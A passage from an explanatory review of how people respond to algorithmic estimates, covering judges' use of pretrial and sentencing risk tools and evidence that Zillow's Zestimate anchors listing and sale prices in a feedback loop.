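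Albright's data end in June 2013, so they don't cover most of this decline. An automatic anchoring effect wouldn't obviously wear off with time. Judges might instead have learned that overriding the recommendation had no consequences for them, or a few well-publicised crimes might have taught them that following it did little to protect them. They might also have decided that the tool was less accurate than they first thought, in which case giving it less weight was sensible.

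Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the newer field evidence and conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They report that judges often override the tools' recommendations, and that a sentencing tool in Virginia also lost influence over time. In their view, the evidence doesn't suggest that judges rely too much on these tools.

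The review's conclusion that effects are modest depends partly on which studies one trusts. It cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. If 40% of people would be incarcerated without a tool, that ratio implies about 30% with one, which is not a small reduction. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, for instance because courts often change other practices when they adopt a tool. The randomised trial avoids this problem, but it tested one tool with one judge.

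The evidence against over-reliance is also weaker than it looks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that judges who saw the recommendations in the Dane County trial followed them 70% of the time, but that is how often the judge agreed with recommendations without seeing them. The rate was 75.5% when the judge received the printout. Neither figure alone measures reliance. Judges can also override a tool often and still give it more weight than it deserves.

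Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also discuss the omitted payoff problem, which is that a judge may consider more than the risk that the tool predicts. A judge may give a low-risk offender a long sentence as punishment for a grave crime without doubting the score. A benchmark weight calculated from prediction errors would then be the wrong standard for the decision. Bail is easier to study because the law usually limits judges to considering the risks of flight and new crime.

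Some overrides improve on the algorithm's recommendations. The review describes work by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges, a minority of whom outperformed the algorithm. The judges who outperformed it were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. Those who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. A court that tries to reduce all overrides would therefore also lose some that improve decisions.

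### House-price estimates that feed on prices

The property website Zillow publishes an automatic estimate of a home's value, called a Zestimate, for about 104 million American homes. Sellers and buyers can see it, and the prices they agree on become inputs for later estimates, whereas most decisions described so far have no effect on the next score the system displays. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) describes the worry that displayed prices anchor sale prices, which then train the next version of the algorithm.

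In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) used three updates to Zillow's algorithm in 2019 to study whether its home-value estimates, called Zestimates, influence sale prices. A correlation between the two wouldn't show influence, because both reflect the home's quality. The updates suddenly changed the estimates for most homes, although the homes were the same. The researchers tracked about 800,000 properties in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, and used only the part of each change that followed from recorded features such as size and age. They assume that buyers and sellers didn't also revise how they valued those features when the updates happened.

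A Zillow estimate that was 1% higher before a home went on the market led to a listing price 0.73% higher, or 0.58% higher when Fu and colleagues used only homes listed within about a month of an update. The effect is large, but it may not be anchoring, because Zillow updates its algorithm to make it more accurate, and the algorithm draws on more information about local prices than many sellers have.

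Among homes with the same listing price, a 1% higher Zestimate after listing raised the sale price by only 0.08%. That figure comes from 1,059 sales, and its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.16%. It leaves out any effect that passes through the listing price. If a Zestimate leads a seller to ask for 7% more, buyers may pay some of that extra without seeing the estimate, as the experiment with estate agents suggests. The full effect of a 1% higher Zestimate on the sale price is therefore probably larger than 0.08%.

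Whether errors build up depends on how much of an error survives each trip around the loop. If a share *k* survives each time, then:

error after *n* rounds = *k*<sup>*n*</sup> × first error

With *k* = 0.7, an error of 20% falls to 14% after one round and to less than 1% after nine. It would stay at 20% only if *k* were 1, and grow only if *k* were larger. Fu and colleagues simulated a market of 10,000 homes in which estimates suddenly became 20% too high on average. Prices returned to normal after about 60 weeks. The simulated sale prices seem to respond to the Zestimate but not to the listing price, so real errors might last longer.

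They also looked at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which pushed sale prices unexpectedly up in some postcodes and down in others. The gaps closed within a few months, which suggests that the loop didn't preserve these disturbances. However, the disturbances began with buyers rather than with mistakes in Zillow's estimates.

Even when errors fade, the feedback loop can make the algorithm look more accurate than it is, just as suggested labels can inflate the measured accuracy of the models that generate them. Suppose a home would sell for $400,000 without a Zestimate, the Zestimate is $440,000, and the sale price moves halfway towards it, to $420,000. Zillow would record an error of about 5% instead of 10%. In 2022 Zillow claimed a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for other homes. Much of that difference probably comes from Zillow revising its estimate towards the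 listing price once a home is listed.

Errors that average zero could still shift the market if people respond more to errors in one direction. Suppose half of all estimates are 10% too high and half are 10% too low. If sellers pass on half of each overestimate and ignore every underestimate, listing prices rise by 2.5% on average. A later study summarised in NYU Stern's *Zillow's Zestimate* suggests that overestimates can make homes take longer to sell, while underestimates can lower the sale price. It also finds that Zestimates raise sellers' profits by about 4% overall, because sellers who are less uncertain about a home's value can hold out for better offers.
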